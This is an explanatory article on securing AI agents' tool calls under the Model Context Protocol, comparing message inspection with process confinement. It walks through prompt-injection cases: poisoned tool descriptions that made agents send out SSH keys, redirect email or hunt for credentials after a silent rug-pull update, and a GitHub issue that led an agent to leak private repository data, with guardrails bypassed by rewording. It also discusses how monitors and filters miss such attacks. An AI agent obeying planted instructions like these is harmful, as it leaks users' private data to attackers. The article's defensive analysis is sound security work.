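# Message inspection and process confinement in the security of AI agents' tools

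## How tool calls travel and where they can be controlled

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for example by searching the web, editing files, querying a database or sending an email. The model only produces text, so every action goes through a tool, often a separate program written by someone other than the agent's developer. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024, is now the most widely adopted way to connect agents to tools. It defines the messages between an AI application and its tool servers, the programs that offer it tools. Model Context Protocol (2026), the July announcement of the standard's current version, reported close to half a billion downloads a month for its main developer kits.

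Harm from tools can come from outsiders who plant instructions in data that the agent reads, suppliers who distribute compromised tool servers, or the agent itself when it oversteps its task (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025, *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)*). Of these, only the supplier starts with code running on the user's machine.

Defenders can read the messages between application and tool, and warn or block when something looks wrong (message inspection). They can also limit what the tool's program can do on the computer, whatever its messages contain (process confinement). Which one helps depends on where in a tool call the harm happens.

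### One call from start to finish

Suppose a user has installed a tool server that converts documents, and asks the agent to turn a report into a PDF.

The application first has to reach the server. For a server on the user's own machine, a configuration file names a command and the application runs it. The program is now running, and nobody has sent a message yet. The application then sends a request called `tools/list`. Stripped of identifiers and version data, the reply looks like this:

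```json
{ "tools": [ {
    "name": "convert_file",
    "description": "Convert a document to another format",
    "inputSchema": { "path": "string", "format": "string" } } ] }
```

The application puts this entry into the model's context, the text from which the model works. Because the description is ordinary prose and sits beside the user's request, attackers have hidden instructions in descriptions, an attack called tool poisoning. The list can change later, and a server can send a notification when it does.

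The model now picks a tool and fills in the arguments. The application turns that choice into a `tools/call` request:

```json
{ "method": "tools/call",
  "params": { "name": "convert_file",
    "arguments": { "path": "/home/ana/report.docx", "format": "pdf" } } }
```

The server does its work and replies:

```json
{ "content": [ { "type": "text", "text": "Saved /home/ana/report.pdf" } ],
  "isError": false }
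```

The result also goes into the model's context. The model may then request another call or answer the user. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a loop that runs until the model gives a final answer or the agent stops it, for instance after a timeout.

Older versions of MCP opened each connection with a handshake to exchange versions and capabilities. The July 2026 version dropped the handshake. Each request now carries its own version data and the identity of the application, and requests sent over the web also carry the tool's name in a header. A gateway can therefore refuse a tool by name without reading the message body, so simple rules about messages take less computation. The change adds no information about what the program does between the call and the result.

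### Local and remote servers

MCP has two standard ways of carrying messages. Under standard input/output, the application launches the tool server as a subprocess, and the two exchange one message per line over the text streams that an operating system gives every program. Under HTTP, the server is an independent process with a web address and can serve many applications, and each message from an application is a separate web request. Model Context Protocol's examples are, respectively, a file-system server that the Claude Desktop application starts on the user's machine and the error-tracking company Sentry's server, which runs on Sentry's own platform. The messages mean the same thing either way, according to Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026).

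Who can confine a server program depends on where it runs. The operator of a remote server controls the machine, so the user can decide little beyond what data to send and which accounts to connect. The user controls the machine that runs a local server, but by default the server is usually an ordinary process with the user's own privileges. It can open any file the user can open, start other programs and contact any address on the internet. Bühler and colleagues report that many servers run this way, without isolation.

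Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* recommends that applications warn users about these privileges and launch local servers in a sandbox, a restricted environment with little access to files and the network until the user grants more. This is a "should" in the specification's terms, so an application can skip it and still conform. The same guidance recommends standard input/output for local servers because it limits access to the server to the application that started it. This keeps other programs on the machine from reaching the server, but it doesn't restrict what the server can do to the machine.

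### Five places for a control

Tool calls can be controlled at several points along this route. These points differ in what information is available and what a control can stop.

| Control point | Information available | What it can stop | What escapes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan before installation | Code, package details, tool descriptions, configuration | Installation of a suspicious server | Behaviour that starts later, or arrives with an update |
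| Approval prompt | The start command, or a tool's name and arguments | A command or call that the user refuses | Whatever the program does after approval |
| Message proxy | Every protocol message in both directions | A message, and with it a call or a result | The program's own access to files and network |
| Operating system | Requests to open files, start programs, make connections | Any access outside the permitted set | Misuse of permitted access |
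| Network exit | Destination, port, amount of data | Connections to addresses not on a list | Data sent to a permitted address; harm that needs no network |

Scanning is the earliest control, and someone has to choose to do it. Errico and colleagues point out that the official registry of tool servers requires publishers only to prove that they own a code repository or a web domain, with no code review or malware scan.

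Approval prompts appear either before a local server starts or before each tool call. For the first kind, Delimarsky (2025), in *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation*, required applications offering one-click installation to show the exact command, untruncated, and wait for the user's consent. The remaining risks listed in the proposal include users who approve a malicious command anyway and commands that look legitimate. For the second kind, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call and that applications show the arguments first. According to *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025), applications ask for approval by default and display the tool's name, parameters and result. In the example, the user would see `convert_file` and the path of the report, which match the user's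 request.

A tool's network connections need not appear in its messages, so a message proxy alone can miss traffic at the network exit. *AegisMCP* (2025), an intrusion detector for agents on small devices, therefore keeps two logs. Its proxy logs each call's tool name, status and result length, while a separate monitor logs each outgoing connection's destination, port and byte count. The system matches the two logs by time and session.

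*MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) sorts 49 attacks by the part of the system that should stop them. It uses six layers: the model and its training, the application, the client software that handles the protocol, the tool server, the transport, and the registry and supply chain. Each attack gets a primary layer, the earliest point at which somebody has both the information and the authority to prevent it, and a secondary layer that limits the damage if prevention fails. A scan before installation belongs to the registry layer, the approval prompt to the application layer, and the operating system's controls to the tool server layer. The network exit has no layer of its own. The transport layer is the channel between application and server, so it doesn't include connections that the tool's program opens by itself.

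The taxonomy is useful for asking who is responsible for defending against an attack such as the "rug pull", in which a tool behaves well until people trust it and then turns malicious. The registry is the primary layer but can only check static information, so Rostamzadeh and colleagues use the application as the fallback, because the changed behaviour becomes observable there. That works if the change reaches the application, for example as a rewritten description. If the program starts reading other files but returns the same results, the change isn't visible to the application.

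MCP-DPT's coverage figures deserve less weight. The paper also rates 13 defences by whether their design puts them in a position to address an attack, without testing any of them. It concludes that protection clusters around tools and is thin at the application, transport and supply-chain layers. That may well be right, but the figures are inconsistent. The text gives every product except one zero coverage of the transport layer, while the accompanying table gives two others 25%. MCP-DPT also classes message gateways as "isolation" because they stand between agent and tool. Such a gateway isolates the agent from certain messages, but it doesn't reduce the access that the tool's process has.

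### How an operating system confines a program

To open a file or a network connection, a program must make a system call to the kernel, the core of the operating system. *Access Control Fundamentals*, a textbook chapter, describes in general terms how the system authorises requests from processes to perform operations on objects such as files and sockets. Ordinary desktop systems grant access mainly by user, so the document converter can access everything its user can. Process confinement adds narrower rules for that one program.

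A container gives a group of processes its own view of the file system, the network and the other running programs. If the view includes only one folder, the program can't open anything outside it. Containers share the host machine's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel can let a program escape. A virtual machine runs its own kernel on simulated hardware, so a program trying to escape has to get through the much smaller interface that simulates the hardware. A virtual machine uses more memory than a container and usually starts more slowly.

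System-call filters give finer control. On Linux, a process can run under a filter that blocks certain types of call, such as those that open network connections. The filter can check a call's type and numeric arguments, but it cannot read a file's name, which is stored elsewhere in the program's memory. The filter alone therefore cannot allow access to one file and block access to another.

eBPF is a Linux facility for loading small programs into the kernel. The kernel first checks that such a program will finish and will not touch memory it shouldn't, then runs it whenever a chosen event occurs, say the opening of a file. The eBPF program can record the event, and at some points it can also refuse the operation. Whether that amounts to watching or to confinement depends on the rule somebody writes for it.

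Network access usually gets a separate rule, an egress allowlist, which names the only destinations that the confined program may contact.

### Detection, enforcement and identical messages

Detection means judging from observed evidence whether something is harmful, and then warning or blocking. Enforcement means limiting what a program can do by a fixed rule, without judging its intent. A proxy that blocks a message because it looks like an attack is still doing detection, since it has to recognise the attack first. MCP-Guard, one of the defences in the MCP-DPT survey, bases every block on a judgement about text. It first matches messages against known patterns, then runs a trained classifier, then passes the uncertain cases to a language model.

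Some rules about messages do count as enforcement. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) describes a gate that gives each server a closed list of permitted tools. If an injected instruction gets the model to request an unlisted tool that deletes every email, the request never leaves the application, and nobody has to work out whether it was malicious. Metere notes that the gate does not stop an admitted server from misbehaving within its permitted tools. The gate controls which calls the agent can make, but not what the server does when it receives one.

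If a harmless run and a harmful run exchange identical messages, no rule based only on those messages can tell them apart.

In the harmless run of the earlier example, the document converter opens `report.docx`, writes `report.pdf` and replies that it has saved the file. In the harmful run, it does all of this and also reads the user's tax return from another folder. The tool list, the call and the result are the same in both runs, so any deterministic rule based only on these messages must either allow both runs or block both.

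A more sophisticated detector has the same limitation. Suppose it returns a probability and blocks this exchange with probability *p*. It then blocks a share *p* of both the harmful and the harmless runs. If one run in a thousand is harmful, one in a thousand of the blocked runs is harmful too, the same as with random blocking. A larger model or more training data would not change this figure, because the input lacks the information needed to tell harmful runs from harmless ones.

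If the converter is confined to a container that holds only the folder with the report, its attempt to open the tax return fails.

The argument assumes that an attack leaves no trace in the messages. This is a strong assumption, because many attacks do leave something that inspection can examine, such as an instruction in a description, a strange argument in a call or private data in a result. The harmful run might also take a few milliseconds longer, but conversion times vary anyway, so a rule about timing would still be a guess. The argument also covers only rules about messages. A scan of the converter's source code before installation might well have found the extra file access.

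The same reasoning shows a limit of confinement. Suppose the converter leaves the tax return alone but changes a figure in the report as it writes the PDF. It opens the same input, writes to the same output and reports the same success as a benign converter, so neither a rule about file access nor a rule about messages can distinguish the two runs. Bühler and colleagues accept that access control in general cannot prevent an attack that stays within what the policy permits.

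### The older theory

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, described a reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by a program to reach a file or another resource. It must meet three conditions: every access goes through it, nobody can tamper with it, and it is small enough to analyse and test completely. A message proxy can meet the first condition for messages but not for files, since the tool's file accesses never pass through it. An operating system's kernel can check both file accesses and connections, but a modern kernel has millions of lines of code, so it is far from meeting the size condition.

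A year later Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how to confine any program so that it can pass information only to its caller. Much as in a tool call, a customer gives confidential data to a service that somebody else wrote. Lampson found many ways for such a service to leak data. It can write to storage that another program reads later, or hide information in a legitimate output, such as the bill it sends. It can also use covert channels, which nobody designed to carry information, for instance by varying the load it puts on the machine.

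Most tool sandboxes are designed to be less strict than this. A container with an egress allowlist, for example, deliberately leaves some legitimate channels open. Lampson's exception for the caller also means something different now, because a tool's caller is an agent, which may pass the result to another tool.

Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) showed that a monitor that watches one run of a program and halts it before a violation can enforce only safety properties. These are rules of the form "this bad thing never happens", where a violation occurs at a definite step, such as "never open a file outside this folder". The monitor cannot enforce "nothing about the tax return reaches an outsider", because whether an output reveals something depends on what the program would have sent had the tax return been different, and a single run does not contain that information.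 It can enforce a stricter substitute, such as "send nothing after reading the tax return", but this also blocks some harmless work. A message inspector observes less than Schneider's monitor and cannot enforce even the folder rule, because it does not see the file being opened.

Three questions largely determine whether message inspection or process confinement could have helped in a particular incident. Did the harm pass through the message channel? If it did, could anyone have distinguished it there from normal use? And if the tool's program had been confined to what its job required, what could it still have done?

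## Poisoned tool descriptions, an attack carried in the messages

Message inspection is better suited to tool poisoning than to any other attack. The attacker's instruction works only if the model reads it, so it must first cross the message channel in the reply to `tools/list`. A proxy on that channel can read the full text, though distinguishing it from an ordinary description is harder.

### The 2025 demonstrations

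Invariant Labs, an agent security company, first described the attack in its *MCP Security Notification* (2025). The company wrote a tool that adds two numbers and connected it to Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. The tool's description contained hidden instructions to read two files before using the tool and pass their contents along in an extra text parameter. The files were the editor's MCP configuration, which often includes credentials for other servers, and the user's private SSH key, which gives access to remote machines. The agent read both files and sent them to the tool's server without telling the user.

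Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but even its expanded dialog did not show the full arguments, so the user could not see the key. The key was still in the `tools/call` message, where a proxy could have found it. Inspection could therefore catch the attack at the call even if it missed the poisoned description.

In a second experiment, Invariant Labs connected two servers to Cursor, a trusted one for sending email and a malicious one with another adding tool. They falsely stated in the adding tool's description that all email had to go to a particular address. The agent sent every message to the attacker, even when the user had named a different recipient. The agent did not need to call the adding tool for the attack to work, because the model reads the descriptions of all connected tools together. Invariant Labs called this shadowing.

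*Jumping the line* (2025), by the security firm Trail of Bits, points out that the descriptions enter the model's context when the application connects, before any tool has been called. An approval prompt for each call therefore comes too late to keep the text out. It can still stop the harmful call that follows if the user notices something wrong in the arguments of a tool they trust.

The attack's success rate depends mostly on the model. In *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, Li and Gao tested poisoned descriptions in four applications with up to three models, running each combination five times. When the hidden instruction told the model to use one of the application's own tools, such as its file reader, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in every run. GPT-4o complied in 20% to 80% of runs, depending on the application. Gemini sometimes identified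 the instruction as abnormal in its displayed reasoning but followed it anyway. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates are a poor guide to how current models behave.

Confining the tool server would have helped only in part. An adding tool needs no network, so a local copy without network access could have received the SSH key but could not have sent it over the internet. But a remote server has the key as soon as the call arrives. In the email experiment, the malicious server did not need to do anything, and the trusted server did what it was permitted to do. Bühler and colleagues' confinement similarly failed to stop a poisoned time server.

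### Descriptions that change after approval

A careful user might catch a poisoned description by reading it before approving the server. Invariant Labs noted that a server can evade this check by changing the description after approval, which is the textual form of the rug pull.

Such a change can arrive without any action by the user. Li and Gao give the example of `npx`, a common command for starting local servers. If the configuration specifies the latest version, `npx` fetches it from the package registry at every start. The operator of a remote server can change the text without releasing a package. Narayan, Jyoti and Singh (2026) point out in *ChainWatch* that MCP gives the client no built-in way to detect that a definition differs from the one the user approved. The protocol's change notification prompts the application to fetch the list again, but doesn't require it to ask the user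 for approval again.

Microsoft (2026) describes a hypothetical attack on a finance department. An agent that answers questions about suppliers uses an outside service to check bank details. An update leaves the tool's name and visible summary unchanged but adds hidden instructions to its description. When an analyst next asks a routine question, the agent collects the last thirty unpaid invoices and attaches a summary of them to its call to the service. The service returns a plausible answer and keeps the data. Every step is within the agent's permissions, and the data goes to a server on the company's allowlist, so a network rule wouldn't stop it. Microsoft names no affected organisation, but it reports that such techniques appeared in 2026 against a growing range of enterprise agents.

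The best-documented attempt outside a laboratory is a campaign that Pillar Security found in August 2026. *Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026) reports that one GitHub account submitted 23 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's files) to unrelated software projects within 74 minutes. Most of them added a tool server called `productivity-suite` to the project's MCP configuration. The server offered two harmless tools, one for formatting text and one for summarising it.

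The server counted each client's tool calls. After the third call, it replaced its tool descriptions with instructions to look for SSH keys, cloud credentials and other sensitive files, and to hide this from the user. Pillar's researchers triggered the change with harmless text requests and matched the result to the server's public source code. A short test before installation would have shown only the harmless descriptions.

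When Pillar reviewed the 23 requests, 19 had been closed without being merged and four were still open. Fogel reports no victims, so Deadbugz is evidence that somebody tried to distribute such a server, but not that the attack succeeded. Seventeen of the requests pointed to a remote server, whose program a user could not have confined. Fogel recommends that clients store a fingerprint of each tool definition at approval and check later versions against it. Invariant Labs had given much the same advice sixteen months earlier.

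### How mcp-context-protector works

Trail of Bits built this comparison into a free tool, mcp-context-protector. The tool is a wrapper, a program that sits between the application and one tool server and passes messages between them. The application connects to it as it would to any tool server, so neither the application nor the server needs changes.

The user first configures the application to start the wrapper, which then starts or contacts the real server. Trail of Bits' *We built the security layer MCP always needed* explains that the wrapper blocks everything at the first connection, including the tool descriptions, so the model cannot read them yet. The user then opens a separate command-line program to review the server's general instructions and its tools' descriptions and parameters. The program makes terminal control characters visible, because attackers can use them to hide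 text from a person while leaving it readable to a model.

If the user approves, the wrapper saves the configuration in a local file. Security engineers call this trust-on-first-use pinning, since the first approved version becomes the reference for all later ones. Trail of Bits' *mcp-context-protector*, the project's own documentation, specifies what the wrapper then compares:

- the server's instructions
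- the tools' descriptions
- the tools' input schemas, which define their parameters

The comparison ignores the order of tools and parameters. It runs at the start of each connection and again whenever the server reports a change to its tools. The input schemas matter because, in the first Cursor experiment, the stolen key was sent in a parameter that an addition tool did not need.

When the comparison finds a new or altered tool, the wrapper hides it from the application until the user approves it. If the server's general instructions have changed, the wrapper blocks the whole server. In the Deadbugz case, the descriptions that appeared after the third call would have failed this comparison whether or not they looked hostile. Deadbugz also returned hostile text through MCP prompts, the ready-made templates that a server can offer alongside its tools. The documentation does not list prompts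 among the items compared, so a complete pin would need to include them.

The wrapper can also scan tool replies for prompt injection if the user connects a guardrail, a separate system trained to recognise such text. The documentation uses Meta's LlamaFirewall as its example. When the guardrail flags a reply, the wrapper quarantines it and sends the application an error message. The user can read the reply and release it, and the application can then retrieve the original. The guardrail can also assess a changed description while the user reviews it.

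The comparison checks whether the text has changed. This requires no estimate, so the comparison has no miss rate for the fields it covers. Like Metere's closed list of tools, it is enforcement applied to messages. The guardrail estimates whether a text is hostile, so it can miss hostile text or flag harmless text.

The comparison is exact, but it detects only changes to a description after the user has approved it. If the description was poisoned from the start, the wrapper will preserve it. If the server's code changes and its descriptions don't, as in the earlier example of the document converter that also reads a tax return, the comparison finds no difference. The converter needs no hostile text, which makes it a counterexample to Trail of Bits' overview page *Model Context Protocol*, which describes every MCP attack as hostile text hidden in ordinary-looking data.

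A pin also means asking the user about every harmless change. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) reports that 8,900 servers in the official MCP registry had more than one published version. Of these, 51.1% had changed what they advertised between versions, and 40.6% had done so silently, keeping the same identifiers while a description or destination changed. The registry does not record tool definitions, so these figures cover only each server's registry entry. They indicate only indirectly how often a pin would raise an alarm, but they suggest that changes are routine.

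Trail of Bits acknowledges that users who face many such requests may start to overlook signs of an attack or abandon the control. It recommends that organisations with frequently changing servers have security engineers review the changes centrally. Another proposal, the Extended Tool Definition Interface, would have publishers sign their tool definitions. Signatures would show where a change came from, but everyone who distributes servers would need new key management, and a publisher could still sign a hostile description.

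### How well scanners recognise hostile text

A pin still requires somebody to judge the first description and every later change, so software that could do this would help. *Machine Learning-Based Detection of MCP Attacks* (2026) compared several trained models on test data containing malicious and benign descriptions. Two did well, the language model BERT and a simpler statistical classifier. The paper found that no single feature marks a description as malicious and that the whole context matters.

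A description in the registry mcp.so, for a tool that lists emails, tells the model to call another tool afterwards to remove a handled message from the inbox. The instruction is under a tag reading "Important", the same kind of tag that Invariant Labs used in its attack, but here the developer is only explaining how the two tools work together.

Li and Gao found this description with a filter that looks for attention-grabbing tags and variations on the phrase "ignore previous instruction". On mcp.so, the filter and a manual check turned up six suspicious descriptions. Four were demonstrations of the attack, and the other two could lead an application to call the wrong one of two tools with the same name. The total across four registries was 18, again mostly demonstrations. The data dates from the summer of 2025. It gives no evidence that real poisoned descriptions were common, but some may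 well have been present, because a keyword filter misses attacks that use other words.

Other scanners report more alarming results. *Exposed by Design* (2026) audited 414 internet-facing tool servers and recorded tool poisoning findings for 47 of them, about 11%. The two studies looked at different servers a year apart, so both could be right. But a finding does not prove an attack, and scanners raise false alarms for known reasons. A legitimate tool that deletes files, for example, has to say so in its description. *VIPER-MCP* (2026) traced the false alarms of Cisco's scanner to a language model that judged tools by their descriptions without looking at the code, and so labelled legitimately powerful tools unsafe.

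Rewording can defeat both classifiers and pattern rules. Other attacks leave little text to inspect because the tampering is in the server's code. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (King, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports on 4,047 recorded agent sessions, some of them with tool servers whose code the researchers had altered. Detectors that combined system calls with tool descriptions and the agent's transcript generally did better than detectors that used only the system calls or only the text.

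*TrustShiftProbe* (2026) examines servers that behave well at first and turn hostile later. It argues that filters that judge each message separately cannot detect the shift when every reply looks acceptable. A pin can reveal such a change in a tool description because it keeps the earlier version for comparison, but it doesn't help with replies, which are supposed to differ from call to call.

The strongest published scores are for problems that a scanner can test by running the server. An, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FlowGuard*, built a system that sends test calls to a server and checks what happens, so that a string resembling a password, for example, doesn't count as a leak when it is only a placeholder. On a benchmark of 1,880 cases it reached an F1 score of 0.879 for command injection, where an attacker gets a server to run commands of their choice, and 0.942 for file system access.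 F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of alarms that are real, and recall, the share of real cases that raise an alarm:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Neither score covers poisoned descriptions. For those, FlowGuard also has to analyse what the text means, since no test call can establish whether a sentence is hostile. It reported 523 findings across 326 real servers, but this total is not a count of poisoned descriptions, because the system covers several kinds of vulnerability.

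### Why most alarms can be false

A scanner with excellent benchmark scores can still raise mostly false alarms when it checks a registry, because its precision depends on how common attacks are in what it checks. Benchmarks contain many attacks by design, and registries probably contain few.

Suppose that one tool description in 10,000 is poisoned, and that a scanner catches 99% of poisoned descriptions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Both scanner rates are generous assumptions. In a million descriptions, the scanner would flag 99 of the 100 poisoned ones and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. About one in a hundred of its 10,098 alarms would be real.

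Checking the 10,098 flagged descriptions would find 99 attacks, about a hundred times as many as checking the same number at random. A registry with paid reviewers might consider that worthwhile, but the same scanner is a nuisance for a single user. Someone with 50 harmless tools has about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming errors are independent, and may never encounter a real attack.

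| Assumed situation | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan a million descriptions, 1% false-alarm rate | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| The same with a 0.01% false-alarm rate | 99 | 100 | 50% |
| 1% false-alarm rate, but scan only 50,000 changed descriptions, which include all 100 poisoned ones | 99 | 499 | 17% |

Catching the last 1% of attacks would barely change the first row. Reducing false alarms or scanning fewer harmless descriptions would help far more. The third row shows how a pin could help a classifier by passing on only the text that has changed. This assumes that every attacker waits until after approval to poison a description, as the Deadbugz server did. Descriptions poisoned from the start would still need a check at installation, with the same poor odds as in the first row.

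## A private repository leaked through authorised calls

A non-malicious tool server with accurate descriptions can still leak private data to an outsider. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrated this with GitHub's official tool server. The attacker's text arrived in the result of a tool call, so neither pinning nor scanning the tool descriptions would have caught it.

### The sequence of calls

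Invariant Labs set up a GitHub account with several private repositories and one public repository, which held a small Pacman game. Anyone on GitHub can post an issue on a public repository to report a bug or ask for a change. The researchers posted one containing instructions for an agent. Then, acting as the account's owner, they connected the Claude Desktop application to GitHub's tool server and asked Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues.

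The agent read the issue, collected information from the private repositories and put it in a pull request on the public one. Anyone could now read the name of a private project, the owner's plan to move to South America and the owner's salary.

| Call | What crossed the message channel | Why GitHub allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Read the issues of the public repository | The attacker's instructions, in the result | The issues are public |
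| Read from the private repositories | The private text, in the result | The owner's credential covers them |
| Open a pull request on the public repository | The private text, in the arguments | The owner may write there |

A proxy could have read all of this, though it could not have seen the document converter open a tax return. Telling the leak apart from normal use is harder, because developers do move text from private to public repositories, for instance when they publish a finished feature. Whether this user wanted that depends on what they asked the agent to do, and that request goes to the application and the model without crossing the message channel that the proxy reads.

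The issue itself was a better target for detection, but Invariant Labs reports that many off-the-shelf prompt injection detectors missed it. By default, Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each call, and an attentive user might have noticed the salary in the last call. The company notes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop checking the calls.

GitHub (2025) later added a check that scans calls involving public repositories for exposed secrets, such as access tokens, and blocks them by default. A salary isn't a secret of this kind, and GitHub warns that the check won't stop leaks of other data.

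### Why a container would not have helped

If the owner had run the tool server in a container with no access to personal files and an egress allowlist containing only GitHub, every call would still have succeeded, because each was a request to GitHub that the server is designed to make. The server's process read no local files and contacted no unfamiliar addresses. The harm happened on GitHub's machines, when GitHub published a pull request in the owner's name.

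GitHub Agentic Workflows later had the same problem, even though it confines its agent. It runs the agent automatically when something happens in a repository, such as a new issue. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes a container for the agent with firewalled internet access, and a separate container for the gateway that launches its tool servers. It also lists public issues, pull requests and comments as places where a hijacked agent could put secrets. A firewall that lets the agent work on GitHub does not stop it from posting there.

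In July 2026 the security firm Noma demonstrated such a leak and named it GitLost. According to SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026), Noma opened an issue in an organisation's public repository, and the agent replied with a public comment containing a private repository's README file. Nobody had to approve the comment. GitHub had guardrails against this behaviour, but a small change in wording bypassed them. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reports that the flaw has no code fix and that Noma proposed a warning in the documentation about sharing keys between repositories. Both GitLost and the Pacman case were demonstrations by researchers, and the reports name no victims.

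### Rules that remove one of three conditions

Willison's commentary *GitHub MCP Exploited*, which shares its title with the original report, attributes the leak to a "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send information out. Removing any one of these stops the attack, and a fixed rule can remove any of the three.

Narrower credentials remove access to private data. GitHub's tool server uses an access token, whose owner chooses which repositories it covers and whether it allows writing to them. If the token had covered only the Pacman repository, GitHub would have refused the second step. GitHub makes this check on its own machines, so the check works wherever the tool server runs.

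According to GitHub's documentation, an agent in Agentic Workflows can by default read only the current repository and public ones. Someone must add another credential before it can read other private repositories. Noma's test workflow had this additional access. People grant it because some tasks need it, so a rule that only limits credentials tends to loosen over time.

Invariant Labs proposed a rule that leaves the token's broad access in place but limits each session to one repository. A proxy compares the repository named in each call with those in earlier calls and raises a violation if they differ. The agent could still work on private and public repositories in separate sessions. Like Metere's closed list of tools, the rule is enforced on the message channel, and it does not depend on judging the issue's text. It also blocks legitimate tasks that span two repositories.

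GitHub (2025) introduced a lockdown mode for its tool server to limit exposure to malicious instructions. In public repositories, the mode shows the agent only content from people with push access (permission to change the code). The server returns an error when the agent requests an outsider's issue, and it removes outsiders' comments from longer results. The mode would have hidden the issue in the Pacman case.

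Lockdown is of no use when the agent's job is to read what strangers write. GitHub's guidance lists sorting new issues and detecting spam among the reasons to turn it off, provided the workflow has other safety controls. With or without lockdown, the same release strips invisible characters and hidden markup from issues. This removes text a person couldn't see, but an instruction in plain English still gets through.

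The user can remove the third condition, a way to send data out, by turning on the server's read-only mode. The agent then has no tool for opening a pull request, which is a serious limitation if its main job is to write code.

### ChainWatch and the judgement of sequences

If the work needs all three conditions, a defender can still look for suspicious sequences of calls. Narayan and colleagues designed ChainWatch, a proxy that assesses the whole session, to do this. It converts each call into 20 numbers that describe features such as the type of action, the sensitivity of the arguments, the time since the last call and whether the result contains text phrased as an instruction.

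A hidden Markov model, which infers an unseen state from a series of observations, then assigns the call to one of six attack stages: reconnaissance, trust building, injection, escalation, lateral movement (spreading to other systems) and exfiltration. Five rules check the stages of the last ten calls. One blocks a call that would send out data from a sensitive read up to five calls earlier.

The paper traces the GitHub case through this design. Listing the repositories is stage 1, reading the issue is stage 3, reading a private file is stage 4, and creating the pull request is stage 6. The fourth call would trigger the rule about reading and sending, and ChainWatch would block the pull request.

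That trace is a worked example, since nobody had built the system. Narayan and colleagues assigned the feature values by hand and had not estimated the model's probabilities from data, so ChainWatch has no measured detection or false-alarm rate. The block also depends on classing the creation of a pull request as a "network" action. The design has a separate "write" category that fits at least as well, and under that label the blocking rule would not fire. By the paper's own definition, the jump from stage 1 to stage 3 should also have produced a warning at the second call, but the trace shows none.

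False alarms are the larger worry. A coding agent that fixes a bug reads an issue, reads a source file and opens a pull request, in the same order as in the attack. The attack differs in the hostile text in the issue and the private origin of the file, so ChainWatch has to recognise at least one of these before the order of calls is much use. Its five rules are fixed, but they act on stages that a model has guessed, so ChainWatch as a whole is a form of detection. The live inspection of tool results in Anthropic's agent products also relies on judgement.

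### Labels that travel with the data

Information-flow control turns the private origin of a file into something a fixed rule can use. The system labels each piece of data and carries the label along as the agent works. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, built a planner called FIDES that tracks two labels. The integrity label records whether data comes from a trusted source, and the confidentiality label can record who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces of data, only people entitled to read both may read the result:

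readers(A and B) = readers(A) ∩ readers(B)

In the GitHub case, everyone may read the issue but only the owner may read the private file. Once both are in the model's context, anything the model writes is labelled as readable only by the owner. Everyone can read a public pull request, so a policy that compares the permitted readers with the actual readers blocks the call. The wording of the issue doesn't affect this comparison, and paraphrasing the private text doesn't remove the label.

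Applied this simply, the rule would stop an agent that had read one private file from posting anything in public, however harmless, for the rest of the session. FIDES therefore keeps such data out of the context where it can. It stores the tool's result in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name, which the model can pass to another tool. If the model needs a fact from the result, a second, quarantined model without tools extracts it in a fixed format.

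CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, separates planning from reading more strictly. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) outlines it, a privileged model writes a short program from the user's request, and a quarantined model without tools extracts information from untrusted sources. Each value carries a record of where it came from and who may read it, and a policy uses that record to allow or deny each tool call. If a user asked for a summary of the open issues, the program would fetch them, have the quarantined model summarise them and show the answer. Text in an issue could make the summary wrong, but it couldn't add a step that reads a private repository.

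A request to fix whatever the issues describe is harder, because the right steps depend on text that the planner isn't supposed to trust. Costa and colleagues call such tasks data dependent. Restricting the quarantined model's answers to a fixed format makes some of these tasks possible, but limits how much of a stranger's request can reach the planner.

FIDES and CaMeL both did well on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks with prompt injections. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack. With the policies enforced, it completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner when using GPT-4o and 16% more when using OpenAI's o1, both models from 2024. With the policy checks off, practical attacks succeeded against every planner tested, including FIDES, so the protection came from the policies people had written. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL eliminated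 nearly all the attacks while keeping comparable task performance.

These guarantees depend on correct labels, and CaMeL can mislabel a reply from a server that keeps state between calls. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes another gap that arises when several agents work together. Text that one agent correctly treats as untrusted can reach the next agent's planner as an instruction, and the second agent then leaks the data. CaMeL is also hard to add to an existing agent. Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection*, point out that it replaces the ordinary handling of tool calls with its own Python interpreter, so developers have to rebuild that layer.

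GitHub has begun using labels in its own workflows. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes a small reference monitor that compares sets of tags without interpreting them, while separate, GitHub-specific components attach the tags. This monitor comes much closer to Anderson's size condition than a whole kernel does. In that version it enforced integrity but only recorded secrecy, so it could not prevent leaks between repositories. A July 2026 copy of the documentation for GitHub's *MCP Gateway* lists a stricter default, under which an agent working for a public repository can read only public repositories. That rule would have stopped Noma's test workflow from fetching the private README.

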